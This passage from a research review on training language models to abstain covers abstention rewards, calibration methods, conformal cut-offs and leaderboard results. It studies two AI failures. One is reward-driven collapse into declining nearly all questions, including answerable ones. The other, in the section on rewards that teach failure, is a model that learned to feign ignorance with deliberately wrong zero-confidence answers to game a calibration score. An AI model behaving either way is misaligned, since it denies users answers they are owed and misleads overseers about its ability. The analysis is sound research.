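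In the patient's group, two of the six attempts were right, so q is one-third and the advantage of "I don't know" rises from 0.30 to 0.63. In the easier group, five of the six were right, and the advantage falls from −0.71 to −1.37. The adjustment strengthens the incentive to abstain in the first group and to answer in the second, but it leaves the threshold at 50% because 1 − 2q changes sign at q = 0.5. It also does nothing when every reply is an abstention, because q can't be calculated without attempts, so TIAR couldn't get a model like Granite to start answering again once it had stopped.

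The measured gains are small. TIAR beat the ordinary three-valued reward on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 test sets, on a score combining how many abstentions were warranted and how many unanswerable questions the model declined. Accuracy was higher on 11 of 24 test sets. Each result comes from one training run of 20 steps. Adding only 30% of the adjustment produced worse scores than adding none or all of it, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. AbstentionBench mostly tests unanswerable questions rather than missing specialist knowledge.

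### Why a model can drift towards declining everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that under certain conditions this kind of training drives a model to decline nearly everything, including questions it can answer. The model's average reward still rises, so the training appears to be working.

Suppose a model answers a question with probability a, and answering earns m points on average. The model sets a through an internal number v: a is close to 1 when v is high and close to 0 when v is low. Training changes v according to the gradient, which measures how much a small change in v would improve the total score. The gradient has two parts:

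- **Reward:** a(1 − a) × m
- **KL penalty:** −a(1 − a) × β × (v − v₀)

Here v₀ is the value of v in the original model, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The second part pulls v back towards v₀. Both parts contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The process goes as follows:

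1. Answering loses points on average, so training lowers v and the model answers less often.
2. Once answers are rare, the model almost never collects the points for a right one. A small change in v hardly affects the average reward, so the reward's push fades.
3. The KL penalty measures how unlikely the model's usual replies would have been in the original model. Once nearly all those replies are abstentions, a small change in v hardly affects this average either. The pull towards the original model fades too, just when it is needed. The distance v − v₀ keeps growing, but much too slowly to compensate.

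The KL penalty also remains small even when the model declines every question. If the original model answered 88% of the time, the penalty for declining everything is about 2.1β, or 0.02 points at a β of 0.01. Measuring the distance between the two models in the opposite direction would keep pulling the new model back toward the original's behavior, but developers don't normally do that.

This fading makes the model stop answering easy questions only when questions share the same v. Che and colleagues show that if the model can adjust v separately for each question and the KL penalty is weak, it ends up answering the questions above the threshold and declining the rest.

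If there are 100 training questions and L is 4.5, the threshold is 82%. The model has a 25% chance of being right on each of 80 hard questions and a 95% chance on each of 20 easy ones. Answering a hard question loses about 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains about 0.7. Answering all 100 loses about 236 points, so training lowers the shared control, and the model stops answering both the easy and the hard questions.

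The average reward starts at about −2.4 points per question and climbs towards zero. Under the conditions of the proof, the remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The best possible policy, answering only the easy questions, would average 0.15 points. A developer who watched only the reward would see it rise and level off near the best achievable score, and would have to check coverage to notice that the model had stopped answering.

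Collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one prevents it in the class of models covered by the proof:

- **Answering everything loses points on average.** This happens when the share of training questions the model would get right is below the correctness threshold.
- **Questions share a limited control.** The model's confidence can raise or lower v for a particular question, but only within bounds set by a few shared numbers.
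- **Abstaining is something the model does during training.** The result doesn't apply if the model always answers and a separate rule withholds answers later.

A collapsed model can eventually start answering again, once its confidence separates the easy questions from the hard ones, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the separation needed.

### How group normalisation changes the threshold

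Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem once abstention is common. Suppose seven of the eight replies in a group abstain, scoring 0, and one answers. With L at 4.5, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −4.5. Because only one score differs from zero, the standard deviation is proportional to the size of that score, and dividing by it leaves only the sign. A right answer therefore has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65.

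Training now treats errors as if L were 1, which lowers the threshold for answering from 82% to 50%. If the model answers a question it would get right 60% of the time, it should lose 1.2 points on average, but training still encourages it to answer because right answers outnumber wrong ones and both count equally. Once answers become more common than about one per group, the size of the penalty matters again and training discourages answering. The answer rate on such questions settles near one in eight for groups of eight, and near one in 64 for groups of 64. Group size therefore controls how cautious the model is on these questions, although the developer chose L for that purpose.

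Some versions of GRPO discard groups whose replies all have the same score and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent the collapse. The model changes more at each training step, but on average it drifts just as far for the same number of sampled replies.

### Tests on two language models

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Four-fifths of the training questions were trivia that the model got right 15 to 35% of the time, and the rest were trivia that it got right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for declining, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering.

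The researchers trained the 1.5B model three times and tested it on 500 easy questions held out from training. The median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When they forced the model to answer, it still got 94 to 97% right, so training had not removed its ability to answer correctly.

To find the cause, they repeated each run, switching off only the reward signal from the hard questions. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that this signal had made the models stop answering the easy questions. On a fixed set of questions at the end of training, the collapsed models had a reward gradient of zero and a KL gradient of almost zero, but the comparison run had a reward gradient of 108.

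The 7B model, which was trained only once, at first answered about half of the questions it could answer. Its chance of answering also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability of answering the easy questions returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many of them.

These runs subtracted a group average but did not divide by the standard deviation, so they don't test the change in threshold. The researchers tested that change in a simpler setting, training only a four-number control on top of a frozen model. When answers were rarer than about one per group, changing L between 1, 4 and 9 did not affect the training signal, as the theory predicts.

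The proof applies to simplified models in which answers and refusals depend on separate parameters and a separate control chooses between them. It does not cover an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind current assistants, which uses the same parameters for everything. The experiments show that a transformer can collapse in the predicted way, but not that it must. The researchers also built the question mix to meet their first condition, used models from one family, and didn't test refusals in free text, where the model makes no single choice at the first token.

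### Collapse and the studies that avoided it

Neither Wei and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues report a collapse. Che and colleagues give three reasons why this is compatible with their own result. First, both earlier studies set L at 1, so the threshold was already 50% and group normalisation could not move it. Second, the training questions in those studies, especially those with retrieved documents, may have been easy enough that always answering was the best strategy. Third, a rising reward is not evidence against collapse, since the theory predicts that reward will rise even when collapse occurs.

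The earlier experiments allow a rough check of the first condition. In the table, "accuracy" is the share of questions a model gets right when it answers nearly all of them. The Granite and Qwen3 4B figures are for the models before training, and the others are for versions trained without a three-valued reward.

| Model and source | Reward | Accuracy | Threshold | Declined after three-valued training |
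|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B (Jha and colleagues) | −0.25 for abstaining | 47% | 37.5% | 7% |
| Granite 2B | 0 for abstaining | 47% | 50% | 78% |
| Granite 2B | +0.3 for abstaining | 47% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.3 for abstaining | 67.5% | 65% | 41% |
| Qwen3 1.7B (*Honesty over Accuracy*) | L = 10 | 84% | 91% | 90%, then about 40% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | L = 20 | 84% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents (Wei and colleagues) | L = 1 | 60% | 50% | 24% |
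| Qwen2.5 7B without documents | L = 1 | 35% | 50% | 66% |

Extreme abstention appeared only where accuracy was below the threshold. The temporary spike at L = 10 also resembles the 7B model's collapse and recovery, though the spike was much shorter. None of these studies was designed to test the theory, and accuracy changes during training, so the match is at most weak evidence for it.

The last row shows that low accuracy doesn't always lead to collapse. Without documents, Qwen2.5 would lose points by answering everything, but after three-valued training it still answered a third of the CRAG questions and got about three-quarters of those right. The explanation based on easier questions doesn't fit this case. The model may have separated questions better than the proof allows, or training may have stopped before the drift went far.

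Specialist training is likely to meet the first condition. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard of hard knowledge questions with an L of 1. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. A developer could avoid the condition by adding easier questions, but with a strict threshold, few of the questions could then be hard. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and the model gets 98% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right. Answering everything would score at least zero only if hard questions made up no more than about a tenth of the mix, so the model would get little practice on the questions it most needs to learn to decline. Lowering L would allow more hard questions, but it would also teach the model to answer at a confidence too low for questions like the shingles patient's. To fix this, Che and colleagues propose having the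 model answer every training question and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only after training.

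## Experiments that train a confidence estimate and set the threshold later

Che and colleagues propose a form of selective prediction, in which the model always answers and a rule then withholds any answer whose confidence score falls below a cut-off. Because the cut-off is not part of the model, a hospital and a quiz app can use the same model with different cut-offs.

### The risk-coverage curve

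In this made-up example, an assistant answers ten drug-interaction questions and gets six right. The table lists the answers from most to least confident. Each row shows the coverage and risk if the cut-off keeps that answer and every answer above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.93 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.86 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
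| 0.80 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.72 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.61 | Wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.55 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. A perfect estimator would rank all six right answers first, so risk would stay at zero up to 60% coverage and then climb to 40%. An estimator that ranked answers at random would give a risk of about 40% at every coverage. The area under the curve summarizes the ranking in one number, and lower is better. Here that area, calculated as the average of the ten risks, is about 19%, compared with 11% for perfect ranking and 40% for random ranking.

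If the mistake with a confidence of 0.86 is the answer about brivudine, the hospital has to withhold seven of its ten answers to keep it from the patient.

When confidence is well calibrated, the developer can set the cut-off at the required chance of being correct, such as 90%. When an estimator only ranks answers well, the developer needs questions with known answers to find which score corresponds to that chance.

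### What a prompt can do without training

Zong and colleagues' I-CALM changes only the prompt, so it shows how much is possible without further training. The prompt asks for an answer with a stated confidence and offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. It also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

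The experiment compared I-CALM with a plain cut-off on stated confidence, where the cut-off was set to give the same coverage. The questions came from PopQA, which contains many obscure facts.

| Model | Risk with a plain question | Coverage in both tests | Risk with a confidence cut-off | Risk with I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
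| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

Zong and colleagues report that, at equal coverage, I-CALM chose which questions to decline 28.7% better on average than the best alternative. Most of this average gain comes from Llama, the weakest model, which improved by 78%. GPT-5 mini did 8% worse with I-CALM than with the simple cut-off.

All three models also answered too often. A model that answered only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right would have a risk below 30%. In a separate test on GPT-5 mini, raising the announced penalty from 1 to 100 points barely changed the risk (41.8% to 42.5%). Removing the request for a confidence figure had a larger effect, cutting GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25% and making it worse at choosing which questions to decline.

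### Why squared error rewards honest confidence

Training can improve the confidence figure itself if the reward is highest for an honest report. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, has this property. It charges a penalty of (q − outcome)², where q is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

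p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term by changing q, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the penalties are:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
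| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Squaring the distance between q and the outcome means the model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. If the penalty were the unsquared distance, a model that is right 60% of the time would get an average penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.40 for reporting 1.0, so it would learn to claim certainty.

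### Adding the Brier score to the correctness reward

A model trained on the Brier score alone can give an absurd answer, state zero confidence and receive no penalty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fix this by adding a point for a correct answer, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If the model states confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². When q equals the answer's actual probability p of being right, the average reward is p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, and a deliberately wrong one given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with its true confidence.

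The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer, write a short analysis of its uncertainty and then state its confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the two paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions.

They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.10 means the two differ by ten percentage points on average. In each pair of figures below, the first is for training on correctness alone and the second is for RLCR.

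| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.47, 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.49, 0.25 | 0.52, 0.60 |

RLCR turns a useless confidence figure into an informative one with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Asking the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

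RLCR's ranking is less impressive than its calibration. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 for the average token probability of answers from the model trained on correctness alone. A developer with enough labelled questions could therefore have done about as well by setting a cut-off on token probability. RLCR's advantage is that its confidence estimates can be compared directly with a threshold, at least on familiar questions.

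On unfamiliar questions, an average gap of 21 to 25 points is too large for a hospital that wants 90% reliability. The model also assigned high confidence to answers that contradict each other. For example, it might assign 70% confidence to the answer that two drugs are safe together in one attempt, and 60% to the answer that they are dangerous in the next. None of the test sets covered clinical medicine or law.

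### Rewards that teach a model to fail on purpose

Rewards that combine correctness and calibration can encourage deliberate wrong answers if the calibration penalty is too large. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared a range of rewards on three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. If the Brier penalty has weight k, a model that has probability p of being correct and reports that probability honestly receives an average reward of p − k × p(1 − p). This is never negative at k = 1, but at k = 2 it is negative whenever p is between zero and one half. On such questions the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, which gives a reward of zero.

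Qwen2.5 3B learned to do this. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and on the easiest third of DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
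| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the model could have answered, such a reply is feigned ignorance, but it would get a perfect score on a calibration test. A developer could easily miss the problem, because k = 2 did no visible harm on two of the four data sets.

Tan and colleagues prove which rewards are safe from this trick, but a proof about incentives doesn't guarantee that training goes well. One reward that they prove safe combines the Brier score with a logarithmic score and punishes overstated confidence more than understated confidence. Training with it still cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33%. In most of the experiments, rewards that punish overstated confidence more made models less overconfident, which could suit a hospital if accuracy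 holds up.

### Letting the user set the risk

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted one model to serve users with different tolerances for error. They first put a threshold t in each training prompt and set the penalty to match, but how often the model declined to answer hardly changed with t.

They then had the model state a confidence q with every answer, and withheld the answer if q was below the threshold t. For training, they imagined one user for every threshold between 0 and 1. Each user scores a right answer at 1, a wrong one at −1 and an abstention at 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above t. Users with thresholds up to q see the answer, and the rest see an abstention. Averaged over all users, a right answer scores 2q − q² and a wrong one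 −q². This is the RLCR reward, so training with it trains the model for all those users at once.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. Its confidence estimates had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after training on correctness alone and 0.71 for GPT-5. GPT-5 solved more of the problems, 68% compared with 40% for Qwen3-4B.

The result was much weaker on SimpleQA's factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, but the model got only 6% of the answers right and its confidence was too high by about 46 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The rise in AUROC gives that some support, but a user who set a threshold on that confidence would still see many false answers.

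They also tried using the critic, a second network that predicts the reward during training, to estimate confidence. Its estimates had the lowest calibration error on the competition problems, at 0.06, but one of the highest on SimpleQA, at 0.67.

He, He and colleagues (2026), also at ByteDance, later got the first approach to work in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They trace the earlier failure to group normalisation, which usually cancels the size of the penalty, so the model gets no signal about the target in the prompt. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets during training, because a target of 99% would otherwise bring a penalty of 99 and outweigh the rest.

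The 4-billion-parameter model responds to the prompt. Across eight test sets, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49%. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still below the 90% target.

The models fell furthest short of their accuracy targets on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, missed its targets by an average of 37 percentage points. It got 8% right when it had to answer every question, and the average shortfall would have been about the same if its accuracy had stayed at 8% for every target. It answered fewer questions when the target was high, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable.

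Overall, the 30-billion-parameter model had about the same risk at a given coverage as a model trained with RLCR and given a cut-off afterwards, but it could reach lower coverage. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a hospital couldn't set a cut-off between 90% and 100%. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that separate models for each penalty did better than one model with a variable penalty, but He and colleagues didn't compare their model with a set of separate models.

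### Answering better or choosing better

A model trained to abstain can have a lower risk because it is better at picking which questions to decline, or because it knows more of the answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects by tracking each question before and after training.

Take 100 questions, of which the original model gets 40 wrong. After training, the model declines 30, and 24 of those are questions it used to get wrong. That leaves 16 old errors among the 70 questions it answers. If it now gets five of them right but spoils one answer that used to be right, it makes 12 errors, a risk of 17%. In general, at coverage c,

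risk = (original risk)/c − answering gain − ((1 − c)/c) × distinguishing ability

The answering gain is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, here 4/70. Distinguishing ability is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong, here 24/30. Without the answering gain, the risk would be 23%.

The researchers applied this to TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' method of training with a three-valued reward. They compared the trained model with the same model without that training, using a confidence cut-off set to give the same coverage. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions.

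On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model had answered wrongly. The figure was 84.6% for a cut-off on semantic entropy and only 59.5% for a cut-off on token probability. So TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline than a good estimator attached to a model that had never learned to abstain. Its remaining advantage was an average answering gain of 5.1 percentage points.

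That suggests training the model only to answer correctly and leaving the choice to a separate estimator. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select". They gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fitted a probe to the trained model's activations. The rivals were R-Tuning (by a different Zhang and colleagues), TruthRL with three different scores for abstaining, and UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. These are average risks at each rival's own coverage:

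| Rival | Rival's risk | Original model with a probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, average of three versions | 27.4% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

With a probe, TAPS has 1.5 to 9.4 points lower risk than its rivals. The margins over R-Tuning and UCPO are convincing, though the original model with a probe already beats both. The margin over TruthRL is less convincing. TAPS had lower risk in 17 of the 27 comparisons, and its whole average advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.1 points better, while on the other two models it was 0.3 points worse. TAPS seems to roughly match the best method of abstention training while leaving coverage adjustable.

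That flexibility is very useful in practice. Changing TruthRL's score for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than five points in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the higher score made the model answer more questions, 46% instead of 38%. Wei and colleagues had seen coverage change more clearly, and in the intended direction, when the model had documents to read.

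Training for accuracy raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made Llama's own confidence signals, including token probabilities and semantic entropy, less reliable. A probe fitted after training was more reliable. Developers who update a model should therefore refit the estimator too, which again requires questions with known answers.

All of this evidence comes from small open models answering short factual questions. Even the lowest average risk, 21%, would be far too high for drug advice, and a hospital would have to reduce coverage substantially to reach an acceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models and assistants that look things up for future work.

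### Conformal abstention and new specialties

A cut-off that worked on past questions may have been lucky. Conformal methods allow for that by using a set of calibration questions, whose answers are known, to choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied the idea to a Gemini model, using the agreement among repeated answers as its confidence score:

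1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, α.
2. Score the model's answers to n calibration questions.
3. Find the lowest cut-off at which (wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α.

With 199 calibration questions and an α of 5%, the cut-off may let through at most nine wrong answers, since (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%. The 1 added to the number of wrong answers allows for a wrong answer to the next question. Because of it, an α of 1% requires at least 99 calibration questions.

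On average, the model is guaranteed to answer no more than a share α of new questions wrongly. This holds regardless of how the model works or how good the confidence score is, though a poor score makes the model decline more questions.

That error rate is a share of all questions, including the declined ones. If a hospital's assistant answers only 10% of questions and half of those answers are wrong, it still meets a 5% limit. A patient who receives an answer cares about the share of answers that are wrong. Zong and colleagues derive a cut-off on stated confidence that limits this share instead. Both limits hold on average across the whole mix of questions, so a low error rate on common drugs can hide a high one on rare drugs.

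The guarantee also requires new questions to come from the same mix as the calibration questions. The same cut-off lets through more errors in a field where the model is wrong more often. If the hospital sets a 5% error limit using general pharmacy questions and then opens a cancer clinic, the error rate may rise above 5% without any sign of it in the assistant's replies.

Researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to new kinds of questions. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, which requires a batch of new questions but not their answers. Their method is a related one that returns a set of possible answers instead of abstaining. On exam questions from MMLU, their sets contained the right answer more reliably than standard ones when the subject changed.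 *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies abstention itself and includes tests in which the questions switch between Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Both are general-knowledge datasets, so the switch is much milder than one from general pharmacy to oncology.

A model can also meet a limit on errors alone by declining nearly everything. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ask when a developer can promise both a maximum risk among answers and a minimum coverage on a new mix of questions. They prove that no method can always guarantee both if the developer knows only a limit on how much more common any kind of question has become, however much data is available. With more knowledge of the change, the developer can guarantee both by checking risk on labelled questions from the old mix and coverage on unlabelled questions from the new one.

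The method certified few settings when it had to estimate how the mix had changed. Of 1,024 simulated settings, it certified 8 using an estimate, compared with 583 when given the exact change. It never certified a setting in which the guarantee failed. On a real change, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, it did not certify anything.

These guarantees also assume that the model's reliability on a given question stays the same after the change. Reweighting old pharmacy questions can't show how the model handles chemotherapy interactions if none of the old questions involved chemotherapy. The cancer clinic would need new questions with answers that a pharmacist has checked.

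## Measurements of released models on expert questions

Most of the training experiments used small open models. The assistants that patients and lawyers consult are much larger, and outsiders seldom know how their developers trained them to abstain. Testers can still ask these models expert questions and count their right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, the leaderboard that Che and colleagues mention. Its original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and reworded or dropped ambiguous ones. The researchers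 tried the questions on models from many developers and kept the set hard, so error rates are probably higher than on everyday questions. Many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, which makes a drug like brivudine less likely to appear.

Models answer from memory, without search or documents. They are told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Unlike the prompts in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, the prompt doesn't include a penalty for wrong answers, so it sets no confidence threshold for answering.

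A second model then compares each reply with the answer key. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the key gives 24.8:

- **Correct:** "24.8"
- **Partly correct:** "25", which is accurate but not precise enough
- **Incorrect:** "28.0"
- **Not attempted:** a reply that the model isn't certain of the value without checking a source

The last category, "not attempted", is broader than abstention. It includes empty replies and all refusals, even those made for safety reasons. It also includes some replies that contain an answer. In one grading example, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, one of whom is correct. By the same rule, "I don't know, but it could be safe" might count as not attempted, although the shingles patient could act on it.

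Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and two other measures:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The net score sets L at 1, so a model that declined every question would score zero. That would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it declines only 10, and the rate rises to 30/40, or 75%, although the model makes no new mistakes.

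### The leaders in November 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. These were the leaders at the start of November, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (lower effort), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
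| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Together, these figures give the approximate share of questions each model got wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. It declined or only partly answered the other 10%, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the other 37%.

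Per 100 questions, then, Fable gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the penalty:

| Error penalty (L) | Correctness threshold (t) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

The two models tie at a penalty L of about 0.54, which corresponds to a threshold of about 35%. Because the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the true tie point could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.60. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might lower the penalty to half a point, and that change alone would make the two models roughly equal. For drug advice the choice between them is much clearer, since any sensible penalty is far above 0.6.

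Argon's hallucination rate is even lower, but its net score can't be higher than that of Fable, which placed third, so Argon gets at most about 49% of the questions right. If it gets 47% right, it gets about 2% wrong and overtakes Carbon only when L is above roughly 5.

These scores describe how the models behave with one prompt. A hospital could make Fable more cautious by withholding its least confident answers, but the net score doesn't show how well that would work. It also doesn't show how often Carbon declined questions it would have answered correctly, because nobody made the model guess at the ones it declined.

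*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a different rate for Carbon of 4.2% on factual questions after an update on November 7. Readers would likely take this as a share of all questions. The figure is close to Argon's rate on the earlier board, so the article may have confused the two models. Google had not yet released Carbon when the article appeared.

### Entries that combine two models

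The Claude entries are labeled "Default Fallback", so a different model may have answered some questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that safety classifiers can block a request or pass it to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests of this system, requests blocked over cybersecurity went to Claude Opus 4.8, and those blocked over biology or AI research went to Claude Opus 5.

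Artificial Analysis found that the earlier Claude Fable 5 fell back to replacement answers on about 8% of the tasks in its general Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. It included those answers in a combined score, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the replacement answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

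We can't assume the 8% applies to AA-Omniscience, which has different questions. But fallbacks probably matter more in health and science than in law, and an older model may have produced some of the wrong answers and abstentions listed under Fable.

### Whether more capable models abstain better

Models have become much more accurate on expert questions. The highest accuracy was 39% at launch, 57% when GPT-5.5 led an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and 68% by November 2026. The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 over the same period. These figures aren't strictly comparable because version 1.1 changed the questions, but removing easy questions should have lowered most scores.

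Abstention has not improved as steadily. The table includes three models from the launch. The shares of wrong answers and declined questions are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Launch | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Launch | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Launch | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
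| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 answers far more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus and gives a smaller share of wrong answers overall. But on questions it doesn't answer correctly, it more often gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Carbon is nearly as accurate as Fable 5.1, but gives a wrong answer to only about one in nine of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. General ability therefore doesn't determine how often a model declines when it can't answer correctly.

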